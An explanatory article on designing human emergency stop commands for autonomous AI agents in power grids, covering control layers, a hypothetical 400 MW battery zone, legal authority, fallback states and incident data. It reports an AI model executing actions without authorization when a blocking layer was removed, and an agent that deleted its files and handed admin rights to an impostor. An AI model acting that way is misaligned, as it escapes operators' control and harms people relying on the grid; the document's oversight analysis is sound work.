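# Human emergency override of autonomous agents in power systems: designing and testing the stop command

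## What it means to stop an agent that controls part of a power grid

An electric power grid connects generators, storage and consumers through lines and substations. Its operators work in control rooms, where they monitor measurements and send instructions to equipment that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Computers have issued some of those instructions for decades, mostly by applying formulas that engineers fixed in advance. More recently, grid companies and researchers have begun to give software more discretion. This software forecasts, chooses among possible actions and, in a few places, carries out its choice without human approval. An emergency override lets an operator remove that discretion immediately, whether or not the software complies.

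Stopping the agent's software is different from switching off the equipment it controls. An operator who confuses the two can turn a software fault into a power shortage, because a grid must keep supply and demand in balance.

### Layers of control

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires. Swissgrid (2026), the company that runs the Swiss high-voltage grid, says its operators must keep generation and consumption equal at all times to hold the frequency at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when supply exceeds demand, and falls when consumers draw more than generators supply, because the large spinning machines slow down.

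Several kinds of control work on the grid at once, and they differ mainly in speed. The fastest are protection relays, which measure current and voltage at a line or transformer and open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when they detect a fault. Relays protect equipment from damage but do not restore the balance between supply and demand.

If a large generator fails, the rotating mass of the remaining machines initially slows the fall in frequency. Primary control then begins, as turbine governors detect the drop and admit more steam or water. CAISO (2018), the Californian grid operator, told its federal regulator that this response starts within seconds and comes mostly from automatic devices outside the operator's control. Primary control stops the fall but does not return the frequency to its target.

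Secondary control runs from a central computer. Ontario's automatic generation control takes in measurements every two seconds and sends new target values to power plants every four, according to IESO's *QT Regulation Services*. The dispatcher can add manual adjustments, and the full effect takes minutes. NERC sets reliability standards in North America, and its *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) puts economic dispatch and re-dispatch in a separate tertiary layer, which decides which plants should run at what level.

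People do much of the work at that pace. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the job at the French grid company RTE. Operators reroute power by changing how lines connect, raise or lower production, cut consumption by a few percent, or call on batteries. They mostly look for a solution by hand and then try it in a simulator. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power plant can take hours, so operators have to make some decisions long before the problem occurs. Companies that feed in or draw power also file schedules for the hours ahead, and the grid operator pays flexible plants or consumers to make up deviations from those schedules (Swissgrid, 2025).

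Stopping software at one layer should therefore leave the faster layers running. Relays still trip and governors still respond, but governors can draw on only a limited reserve before someone must restore it.

### An agent and its zone

An agent is software that chooses and issues control actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction as a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory and begins again. Unlike traditional automation, which repeats a prescribed routine, an agent can compose sequences of actions that nobody wrote down beforehand. Many recent agents use a large language model for the reasoning step, but the definition also covers an optimiser that activates reserves without a person's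 approval.

The control zone is the set of equipment that one agent or group of agents may command. The agents usually send setpoints, which are target values, in units such as megawatts or volts, for a piece of equipment to reach and hold.

For example, in a hypothetical battery zone, one agent sends setpoints every 4 seconds to 200 battery sites with a combined rating of 400 MW. The sites are discharging 300 MW into the grid and have 150 MWh left. The zone's total output may change by no more than 2 MW per second.

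The average site is small, rated at 2 MW and now producing 1.5 MW, but the whole zone produces as much power as a sizeable power station. At its present output, its stored energy will run out in half an hour. The zone's total output can change by at most 8 MW between one round of setpoints and the next, and by up to 120 MW over a minute. The agent issues 3,000 setpoints a minute, too many for a person to approve one at a time.

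### Stopping, pausing, overriding, taking over, disconnecting

A stop command is a person's order that removes an agent's ability to issue control actions in a zone until a person restores it. The agent may keep running and computing setpoints, but none of them takes effect.

Pausing an agent is weaker than stopping it, because a paused agent keeps its authority and resumes when a timer runs out or some condition clears, perhaps with a plan based on measurements that are now several minutes old. A pause may suit a maintenance check, but it does not suit an operator who has lost confidence in the agent, because the agent can resume without the operator deciding that it should.

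Overriding a single action leaves the agent in charge of everything else. Suppose an operator in the battery zone sets one site to zero. Four seconds later the agent may set it back to 1.5 MW. If the software blocks that, the agent may treat the missing output as a disturbance and make it up from the other 199 sites, at about 7.5 kW each, so the zone still delivers 300 MW. The override then works if the problem was a fault at that site, but not if it was the zone's total output.

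In a takeover, the operator takes on the control work that the agent was doing. This can happen well after the stop, since the equipment may follow a preset rule in the meantime. Takeover is much harder than pressing a button, because nobody can send 200 setpoints every 4 seconds by hand. A person who takes over the battery zone will have to run it more coarsely, for instance by choosing one setpoint for the whole zone and letting simpler software divide it among the sites.

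Disconnecting means opening the breakers so that the batteries no longer exchange power with the grid. Conventional automation already distinguishes this from the loss of central control. *Automatic Generation Control, SCADA Dispatch Instructions, and Fast Start Facility Operational Behaviour* (2024), a specification for power plants from the Australian market operator AEMO, describes a state in which the operator has disabled automatic control, briefly or for longer, and treats it separately from a communications failure. In that state the plant stays connected to the grid but no longer receives its usual stream of instructions.

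### Why a grid has no neutral "off"

Unlike a lathe, which is safe once it loses power and comes to rest, a battery zone supplying 300 MW has no safe resting state, because consumers keep drawing power.

If the operator opens the breakers, the grid instantly loses 300 MW of supply. The limit of 2 MW per second doesn't prevent this because it applies only while the batteries are connected. The effect on the rest of the grid is the same as if a large generator had suddenly failed, and primary control has to compensate. If the batteries were charging instead, opening the breakers would leave a surplus of power.

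Bringing the output down at the permitted rate takes 150 seconds, which gives other plants time to respond, but they still have to replace the full 300 MW. Holding the output at its level when the operator pressed stop may be the most cautious choice for a few minutes. But demand drifts away from that level, and after half an hour the batteries are empty and the grid loses the 300 MW anyway. Holding the output also continues whatever led the operator to stop the agent. If the agent was discharging into a grid that already had too much power, holding 300 MW prolongs the fault.

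The zone's output affects the flow on nearby lines as well as the balance between supply and demand, so replacing it with the same megawatts from a plant elsewhere may restore the frequency but overload a line. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance, and separately for each zone, what the equipment will do once the agent no longer commands it (the fallback state).

### What agents do in control rooms now

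Most AI in control rooms gives advice. The Dutch-German grid company TenneT, for example, uses a tool called GridOptions to propose ways to relieve overloaded lines within the next 24 hours. It lays out evidence for and against several options, and the operator decides. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) calls GridOptions the first AI-based tool of its kind in such a control room, while *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) calls it one of the first. The latter claim is safer and comes from TenneT's own staff.

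The same division of labour appears elsewhere. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning in real-time operations as a source of insights and recommendations. The automation supplier Emerson (2026) announced five agents that monitor equipment in power and water plants and recommend actions. Emerson says that operators "always retain command", though this is a vendor's description of its own product. Agents are also used in planning. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that the American utility Duke Energy uses them to prepare studies of new grid connections, with engineers making the final decisions. Stopping an agent that only advises or plans is easy for the grid because no equipment moves, though the agent's users may miss its help.

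Prototypes go further, but they run on simulators. Argonne National Laboratory in the US built a group of cooperating agents that schedule generation and test what would happen if equipment failed. Its paper *GridMind* describes trials on standard grid models and presents the system as a co-pilot for operators. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, connected a language model to a digital twin (a live software replica) of the Greek transmission network. A separate layer of ordinary code between the two blocked any action with side effects unless the operator had approved it. In 1,416 runs with four language models, no such action got through without approval. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model carried out the action without authorization in all 45 runs that called for approval.

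The second result is the most relevant to stopping an agent because the operator's authority depended entirely on code outside the model. But the trial was a benchmark of 118 tasks on a replica, so its clean record does not show how the arrangement would perform with live equipment. Such a layer is also not common. Mylonas and colleagues compared seven earlier grid assistants and found no description of blocking an action at the moment of execution in their publications, though they caution that a system may have the mechanism even if its publication does not mention it.

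Closed-loop deployment, in which the software's decision takes effect without human action, is rarer. Swissgrid brought its Optimizer Autopilot into live operation between January and May 2025. The tool predicts the gap between supply and demand, determines how much balancing energy the grid needs, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the tool first uses "manual" frequency restoration reserve, so called because a person used to order it, and saves the automatic kind for critical situations. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. Swissgrid's published accounts do not explain how an operator switches the Autopilot off.

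Swissgrid's tool at first only gave advice, and control room staff hardly used it, partly because consulting it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate, and later let the software act on its own recommendations. Five years earlier, Marot and colleagues had argued that a fully autonomous grid would fall short because only people could supply accountability and explanation. The Autopilot handles only one task within a grid that people run, but it shows how a shortage of time in the control room can lead a grid operator to let an advisory tool act on its own.

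Large Chinese systems are harder to classify. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) describes a platform that handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading for a 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan. It also reports that the country's virtual power plants, which pool many small devices and control them as one, had an adjustable capacity of 20.4 GW at the end of June 2026. The battery zone resembles such a pool. Xinhua does not mention whether dispatchers approve the actions, so it is unclear whether these systems belong with the advisers or with the Autopilot.

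### Where an agent's decisions take effect

*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for agentic AI in cyber-physical energy systems. It covers agents that take over the work around the established optimisation programs: deciding which problem to solve, what to do when it has no solution, and in what order to carry out the result. The framework sorts these agents by closing position, the place where an agent's output takes effect with no person in between.

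| Closing position | Where output takes effect | The person's part | Time scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-I, observation | Nowhere outside the agent | Reads the output | Any | |
| M-II, advisory | In the dispatch organisation | Decides on every cycle | Hours to days | Day-ahead plans, outage scheduling |
| M-III, approval | In models and plans | Checks at set points in the work | Minutes to hours | Rescheduling within the day |
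| M-IV, envelope | On physical equipment | Sets limits, steps in when the agent leaves them | Seconds to minutes | Voltage control, storage scheduling |
| M-V, negotiation | In commitments to other parties | Audits afterwards | Settlement cycle | Virtual power plants |

Where an agent belongs in grid operation depends on how much information from different sources the decision needs, how irreversible a mistake would be, and how long a person has to react. Zhang and colleagues rule out agents for protection and primary frequency control, which work in milliseconds to seconds. Engineers accept a device for these tasks because it behaves identically each time and a laboratory can test it exhaustively before installation. An agent whose behaviour depends on what it has just read and remembered cannot pass such a test, and its flexibility has no value in a task that leaves no room for judgement.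 Zhang and colleagues consider agents useful for decisions made over minutes to days, where people already weigh many kinds of information.

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) found that designers in every field it covered gave the language model a slow supervisory role and left stability to conventional control at a lower level. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026) describes a prototype for steering power flows in which the language model only scores control steps. The system calls the model at intervals and reuses the last score in between.

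The battery zone doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Storage scheduling belongs at M-IV, whose range of seconds to minutes already extends below the "minutes to days" that Zhang and colleagues recommend. A 4-second cycle is at the fast end of M-IV. A realistic agent of this kind would probably use a slow planner to make the plan and a fast routine to turn it into setpoints. A stop has to cut off both, because if it stops only the planner, the routine will keep sending setpoints from the last plan.

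A-CPES also grades how much freedom the agent has. A0 means no agent. At A1 the agent may only read, and at A2 it may advise. At A3, when a problem has no solution, it may choose constraints to relax from a list that people approved, but it may not execute the result. At A4, the level the battery agent would need, it acts within a fixed envelope, and at A5 it acts with full authority under supervision. Zhang and colleagues want operators to treat the level like a relay setting and revalidate it whenever the agent's memory or tools change. They would raise the level only on evidence from rare conditions, because months of uneventful operation are little evidence of how the agent will behave in a crisis. For A4 and A5, they also recommend periodic drills without the agent.

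All of this is a proposal by Zhang and colleagues, who present its predicted failures as claims for others to test. Their most contestable claim is that the agent's work is indivisible, so a utility that adopts only part of it gains little. Simpler tools that do one job have saved money. NESO, Britain's system operator, found that software for choosing how lines connect was partly in operation at 13 grid companies, with savings of up to $100 million. Zhang and colleagues could answer that such software is ordinary automation, not an agent.

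The scheme does determine what can keep running after a stop. The agent does all of its work in every closing position, and only the destination of its output differs. A stop command therefore moves the agent from M-IV to M-I. It may continue observing and calculating, which can help the operator who takes over, provided that the fault that prompted the stop has not also corrupted its calculations. At M-V, a stop cannot undo anything the agent has already signed. If the battery agent has sold the next hour's output, the obligation to deliver it remains after the agent loses its authority, and someone else has to find the energy.

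## Deciding who may stop which agent, and what the rules require

The owner of the 200 batteries in the hypothetical zone may have bought the agent from a software supplier, which may rent the language model from an AI laboratory. The grid operator depends on the zone's 300 MW but owns none of the equipment. The laboratory can cut off the model, the supplier can shut down the program, the owner can block the setpoints, and the grid operator can order the owner to block them. If the four have not agreed beforehand who may act, an operator who loses confidence in the agent at three in the morning must first phone the other parties to settle who may stop it.

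Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a stop device is not enough, because someone must also decide who may use it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. For a grid agent, the owner and the grid operator can write down these decisions in a page or two. The document should state who may stop the agent, in which zones, on what evidence, whether anyone may refuse or delay a stop, and who may restart the agent.

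The document should name roles, such as the shift operator, so that someone has the authority to stop an agent at every hour. It should also list the equipment in each zone, because more than one agent may control the same equipment. If a second agent sends voltage setpoints to the same 200 sites, stopping the first still leaves software in control of the batteries. The document has to specify whether one order ends the authority of both.

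### What "absolute" can mean

North American grid law already lets some operators command other companies' equipment, but with exceptions that an "absolute" stop would have to overcome. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act provides for mandatory and enforceable reliability standards, according to *Transmission Operations Reliability Standards* from the federal energy regulator, FERC. NERC writes the standards and FERC approves them. FERC approved a revised set for grid operations in *Order No. 817* (2015).

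NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3* requires generator operators, distribution providers, and balancing authorities (which keep supply and demand equal in an area) to comply with each Operating Instruction from their transmission operator. They may decline only if they physically cannot carry it out, or if doing so would violate "safety, equipment, regulatory, or statutory requirements". So a company may not refuse because compliance costs money, because it trusts its software, or because it thinks the operator has misread the situation.

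NERC applies the same exceptions in IRO-001-4 to orders from reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across a wide area. A company that finds it cannot perform an instruction must tell the coordinator. If coordinators disagree about whether an emergency exists, IRO-014-3 requires them to carry out the plan of the one who identified it, unless that would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A stop document can use a similar rule, so that the agent stops when the grid operator wants it stopped, even if the battery owner's dispatcher wants it to continue.

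NERC's *TOP-001-6*, a later version, entitles a transmission operator to help from its neighbours only after it has implemented its own comparable emergency procedures. Such a condition would not suit a stop command, because an operator who doubts an agent shouldn't have to try other remedies first.

Suppose the grid operator orders the owner to open the breakers at all 200 sites. The owner might lawfully refuse, for example because so abrupt a disconnection would damage equipment. Now suppose the operator orders only that the agent's setpoints stop taking effect. Three kinds of objection remain:

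- The owner may be physically unable to comply because the link to the batteries has failed. No wording can cure that, though good design makes it less likely.
- The owner may fear for people or equipment. Ending the agent's commands harms neither by itself, but what the batteries do next might. The objection loses its force if engineers have already chosen a fallback state that respects the equipment's limits.
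- The owner may have a legal duty to deliver the power that the agent was scheduling. A contract can waive its own penalties for a stop, but it cannot waive a statute, so the owner may need the regulator's agreement in advance.

"Absolute" can therefore reasonably mean that nobody may refuse or delay the order that ends the agent's authority, while the usual exceptions still apply to orders about the equipment's output.

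The authority is stronger still if the operator can stop the agent without anyone else's compliance, for example by blocking it at the command gateway, the component through which all the agent's commands must pass to reach equipment. NERC's standards allow an operator either to act directly or to instruct someone else.

TOP-001 may not cover the battery zone, because it binds only particular kinds of company, and a firm that pools 200 small batteries may not be one of them. It is also unclear whether every stop command counts as an Operating Instruction, which NERC defines as a command to change or preserve the state or output of grid equipment. "Hold 300 MW" clearly qualifies. "Take your agent off control" is less certain, because it changes who chooses the output but not necessarily the output itself. A grid operator can avoid both questions by writing the duty to stop into its contract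 with the battery owner.

### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under paragraph 4(e), the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider, which supplies the system, must build this in, and the deployer, which uses it, must assign people to the oversight. Perez points out that the Act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or on what conditions operation may resume. The Act also does not define a safe state or let any public authority use the button.

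The missing definition matters on a grid because "the system" could mean the agent or the batteries. When the agent stops sending commands, it has halted, but the batteries may still be pushing 300 MW into an overloaded line. The most workable reading is that the agent halts and the equipment enters a safe state. Under that reading, choosing the fallback state is part of complying with the Act.

Whether a grid agent is high-risk under the Act depends on its intended use. Annex III lists as high-risk those AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical infrastructure, including electricity supply. In the text adopted in 2024, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Recital 55 describes it more narrowly, as something that directly protects the infrastructure or people but is not necessary for the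 infrastructure to function.

An agent that decides which customers to disconnect in a shortage has a good chance of meeting either description. The battery agent is harder to classify. Its owner could say that it only schedules storage, which is ordinary operation. A regulator could answer that a malfunction across 400 MW of batteries endangers people who depend on the supply. The regulator's argument seems stronger for large zones, but the wording doesn't settle the question, and a company that waits for an answer before designing a stop command will have built its agent without one.

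The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Once the duties apply, a utility could have more of them than it expected. Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A utility that turns a general-purpose agent into a grid controller may therefore have to build the stop command itself, even though the firm that runs the underlying model knows more about that model.

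Article 26(5) also obliges the deployer to suspend use when it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and the deployer has no independent way to find the risks. This objection applies less to a grid operator than to a bank, because the grid operator measures frequency and line flows with its own meters and can gather evidence for a stop without relying on the agent or its supplier.

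### Voluntary guidance and unfinished bills

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published the most specific official advice in December 2025 with seven partner agencies. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. It recommends limiting how much AI actively controls such equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system changes control logic on its own, safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors should trigger human intervention.

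The guidance also calls for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control. Companies should set performance thresholds for making that switch and include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident procedures. Contracts with vendors should specify when AI features can be disabled and give the operator control. The agencies add that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings.

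All of the guidance is voluntary, though a grid company could already write most of it into contracts. It recommends clear roles but doesn't specify which role should have the authority to issue the stop command. It is also hard to apply to the battery agent, which acts too fast for a person to approve each setpoint. For such an agent, "human in the loop" can only mean that a person sets the agent's limits and can end its authority.

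American legislation has focused on the companies that build AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers above a size threshold to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming. The House referred it to a subcommittee, and Congress has not enacted it. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button".

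In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider beforehand whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The state's later SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents but gives nobody the power to interrupt a model.

These measures could stop an agent without the control room's involvement, but none would put a stop command in a grid control room. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. A utility whose agent depended on either model would have lost access to it because of a dispute that did not involve the utility. The stop document should therefore list the supplier and the laboratory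 as parties who can halt the agent in practice, and require the supplier to give warning if it can.

### What the record of AI incidents can show

Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements by a fixed procedure. After excluding 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, Perez found that nothing interrupted the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80 percent.

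In 340 of those 972 cases, somebody could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in 126. The pattern reverses for agentic systems, where technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases, though 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots.

The 80 percent figure is weak evidence of how likely a stop is to fail on a grid, because the database collects things that went wrong, and an operator who stops an agent in time rarely makes the news. Perez also did not count a system's withdrawal after the harm was complete. The split between legal and technical gaps is even less reliable, because one coding rule assigned deepfakes and similar content to the legal side.

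Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models coding the incidents agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent. Their agreement scored 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez points out that this measure makes agreement look worse when most cases fall into one category. But Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

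The 340 unused stops are the most useful finding for a control room, even allowing for these errors. They suggest that permission to stop an agent is not enough, and that the document should make stopping it someone's duty.

The same study surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop provisions in only seven. Three of the seven apply to systems in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on "intelligent informatization", and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The Korean law allows the head of any central government agency to request an emergency shutdown when people's lives are in imminent danger. The recipient must comply unless it has "good cause" not to, which is much vaguer than NERC's short list of exceptions.

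TOP-001 never mentions agents, but it gives an operator more usable authority over a generator than most of the forty instruments in Perez's survey give anyone over an AI system. The survey left out rules like this one, which cover existing activities to which companies have since added AI. Perez's conclusion that there is little law on stopping AI is therefore too pessimistic for grids.

### Anyone present, or trained staff only

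Who may stop a grid agent depends on what they would be stopping. Some stops are like pressing the red button on an escalator, which anyone may do because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. Others are like halting a chemical plant, a decision left to qualified operators because an abrupt halt can itself cause an explosion or a toxic release.

Letting anyone stop a machine allows a fast response, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until an employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two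 incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but they support telling people plainly that they may use the stop.

If anyone can stop a system, some people will do so wrongfully. Greater Anglia, a British train company, recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Impostors are a greater danger when the command arrives over a network. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone allowed to stop a grid agent remotely will have to prove their identity to something other than the agent.

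Restricting the stop to experts can also fail. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control room staff misinterpreted several alarms, and a gas release killed four workers. California's refinery rules try to combine the two approaches. Any employee, including whoever notices trouble first, may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

A right to recommend a stop works only if the person who uses it gets an answer. On the London Underground, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes. At Holland Park station in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. A technician who reports a misbehaving agent and hears nothing may likewise start opening breakers.

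In the battery zone, the more a mistaken order would disrupt, the fewer people should be able to give it. A needless stop at one site affects 1.5 MW, half a percent of the zone's output, so any technician who sees smoke should be able to stop the agent's control there and disconnect that battery. A needless stop of the agent across the whole zone loses the agent's contribution for a while, but the batteries stay connected, so trained staff in either control room can order it without a second signature. A needless disconnection of the whole zone removes 300 MW at once, so far fewer people should be able to order it.

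This makes it reasonable to grant a broad right to stop the agent, but only while the fallback state is sound. If the batteries' output would drop to zero as soon as the agent lost control, a mistaken stop would do as much harm as a mistaken disconnection, and the owner would have good reason to restrict both.

### Should residents be able to intervene?

People who live with an automated system may see harm that control room operators overlook. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes three levels of authority over such systems. A duty engineer could pause an algorithm for up to four hours if there is an immediate risk. A municipal controller could pause it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service crossed agreed thresholds. A standing civic board with community members could impose a hold of up to 30 days if the harm was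 material, persistent or systemic.

Mushkani tested the idea in a simulated 24-hour power shortage. One group of customers had medical or accessibility needs, and the original controller's cost formula put them at a disadvantage. They lost 49.72 MWh of the 76.51 MWh cut. Relative to demand, their loss was 5.61 times that of everyone else. The override switched to a fallback that capped unequal treatment and protected certain supply lines. The total cut stayed the same, but the vulnerable group's loss fell to 14.22 MWh and the ratio to 0.69.

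The improvement shows what a fairer rule can do when the original rule is unfair, but not that residents would intervene well, because software triggered the override and all the numbers were synthetic. Mushkani's mathematical guarantee is that if the fallback keeps the ratio below a cap at each moment, the ratio over the whole period also stays below it. This holds if the two groups' demand stays in the same proportion, but not in general. For example, if vulnerable customers use most of their power during the day, when all the cuts happen, equal cuts at each moment still leave them with a larger loss over 24 hours.

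The proposal is better suited to reviewing an agent's policy than to handling an emergency. A board that needs days to gather evidence can decide whether an agent should keep choosing which neighbourhoods lose power, and the operator can then carry out the decision in an orderly way. The four-hour limit on the engineer's pause should force a review, but it must not return control to the agent automatically, because the engineer could then only pause the agent, not stop it.

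### A written authority for the battery zone

For the hypothetical zone, the document could look like this:

| Who | May stop | Evidence needed | May anyone refuse or delay? | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator on shift | The agent in the whole zone | Own judgement | No | Grid shift supervisor |
| Battery owner's dispatcher | The agent in the whole zone | Own judgement | No, but must tell the grid operator at once | Grid shift supervisor |
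| Technician at a site | The agent's control of that site | Visible danger or a local fault | No | Owner's dispatcher, once the technician agrees |
| Supplier's engineer | Nothing directly; may recommend a stop | Known or suspected software fault | The grid operator may decline and must record why | Nobody in this role |
| Civic board | Use of a policy, through the grid operator | Measured and lasting harm | The operator may take an agreed time to prepare | Civic board and grid operator together |

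"Own judgement" is a deliberately low standard, because an operator who had to prove a fault before stopping the agent would be gathering evidence while the agent sent new setpoints every 4 seconds. The document should promise that the company will not punish a mistaken stop made in good faith. It should instead require evidence before the agent is restarted, when there is time to examine it.

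## Choosing what the equipment does after the stop

The broad right to stop the battery agent depends on a sound fallback state. If engineers don't specify one, each battery will follow its manufacturer's default for a missing signal, and those defaults may differ across the 200 sites.

### How machines stop

Factory engineers have faced a similar choice for decades. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

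- In category 0, the control system cuts power to the machine's motors immediately. A rotating motor then coasts down unless a brake stops it, according to Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*.
- In category 1, the motor slows along a set ramp with its power still on, and the control system cuts the power once the motor is at rest.
- In category 2, the motor slows along the same ramp but keeps its power at rest, and the control system monitors its position.

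Schneider Electric says the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. A heavy machine may take longer to coast to rest in a category 0 stop than to brake under power, so Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area until the machine has coasted down. wenglor's *Stop Category* permits categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2, presumably because a motor that still has power could start moving again.

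The three categories are easy to apply to the battery zone. Category 0 is opening the breakers at once, category 1 is ramping the output down to zero and then opening the breakers, and category 2 is ramping down but staying connected.

The categories' order of safety for machines does not hold for the grid, though, because disconnecting the batteries leaves the rest of the grid 300 MW short. Category 2 therefore disturbs the grid less than category 0, even though machine builders don't accept it for emergencies. Holding the output at 300 MW has no category, because it corresponds to a machine that keeps running.

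Category 0 is still right for a single battery that is on fire, because losing 1.5 MW barely affects the grid and the people nearby face the same kind of danger as people near a machine. The categories describe only what the equipment does, and the agent loses its authority at the same moment in all of them.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when something breaks. Engineers usually achieve this by making the safe state the one that needs no power or signal. On many trains, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so the brakes come on if a hose bursts.

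A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, though perhaps less well. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its flight controls have to keep working if a computer fails.

In the battery zone, the stop path should be fail-safe, so that a broken link between the operator's button and the command gateway blocks the agent and starts the fallback. The batteries' supply of power to the grid should be fail-operational, because it must continue after the agent, and possibly communications, have been lost. Making the supply fail-safe too, in the machine builder's sense, would mean that a cut cable took 300 MW off the grid, while making the stop path fail-operational would let the agent keep running despite a fault in that path.

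Any broken cable or failed power supply in a fail-safe stop path also triggers the zone's fallback state. Such faults will probably trigger it more often than operators do. If the fallback disrupts the grid each time, staff will be tempted to bypass the stop path, so a mild fallback helps keep the stop in service.

### Disconnecting the batteries

The shock from opening all the breakers depends on how much energy the grid's rotating machines hold. That energy, Eₖ, is proportional to the square of the frequency, so a 1 percent fall in frequency releases about 2 percent of it. When the grid suddenly loses an amount of supply ΔP, the machines make up the difference from this store and slow down. At a normal frequency f₀, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

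ΔP × f₀ / (2 × Eₖ)

On a large 50 Hz grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) of stored energy, losing 300 MW makes the frequency fall at 0.3 × 50 / (2 × 100), or 0.075 Hz per second. On a small island grid with 5 GW·s, the same loss makes it fall at 1.5 Hz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would fall by 1 Hz in about 13 seconds on the large grid and two-thirds of a second on the small one. Governors need a few seconds to act, so they can stop the fall before it reaches 1 Hz on the large grid but not on the small one.

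How fast the frequency falls matters as well as how far, because a rapid fall can trip other generators. According to NESO, smaller generators in Britain have had to carry "loss of mains" protection, which shuts them down if their part of the network separates from the rest. An isolated section that nobody controls can endanger people near the live equipment. Some of this protection detects separation from a rapid change in frequency, which the loss of a large supplier elsewhere can also cause. The volumes accompanying NESO's *Frequency Changes During Large System Disturbances* include an assessment of the risks of adjusting these settings.

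Many older British generators tripped when the grid's frequency changed by 0.125 Hz per second. The usual setting is now 1 Hz per second, sustained for half a second. Disconnecting the battery zone keeps the rate of change below both limits on the large grid but exceeds both on the small one, where other generators could trip too and deepen the fall in frequency.

By the same formula, the 300 MW loss would reach the old limit at a stored energy of 60 GW·s and the new limit at 7.5 GW·s. Stored energy changes through the day as power stations start and stop, and solar panels and batteries normally add none. Engineers should therefore test the fallback against the lowest stored energy the zone is likely to have, for example on a windy night when few large plants are running.

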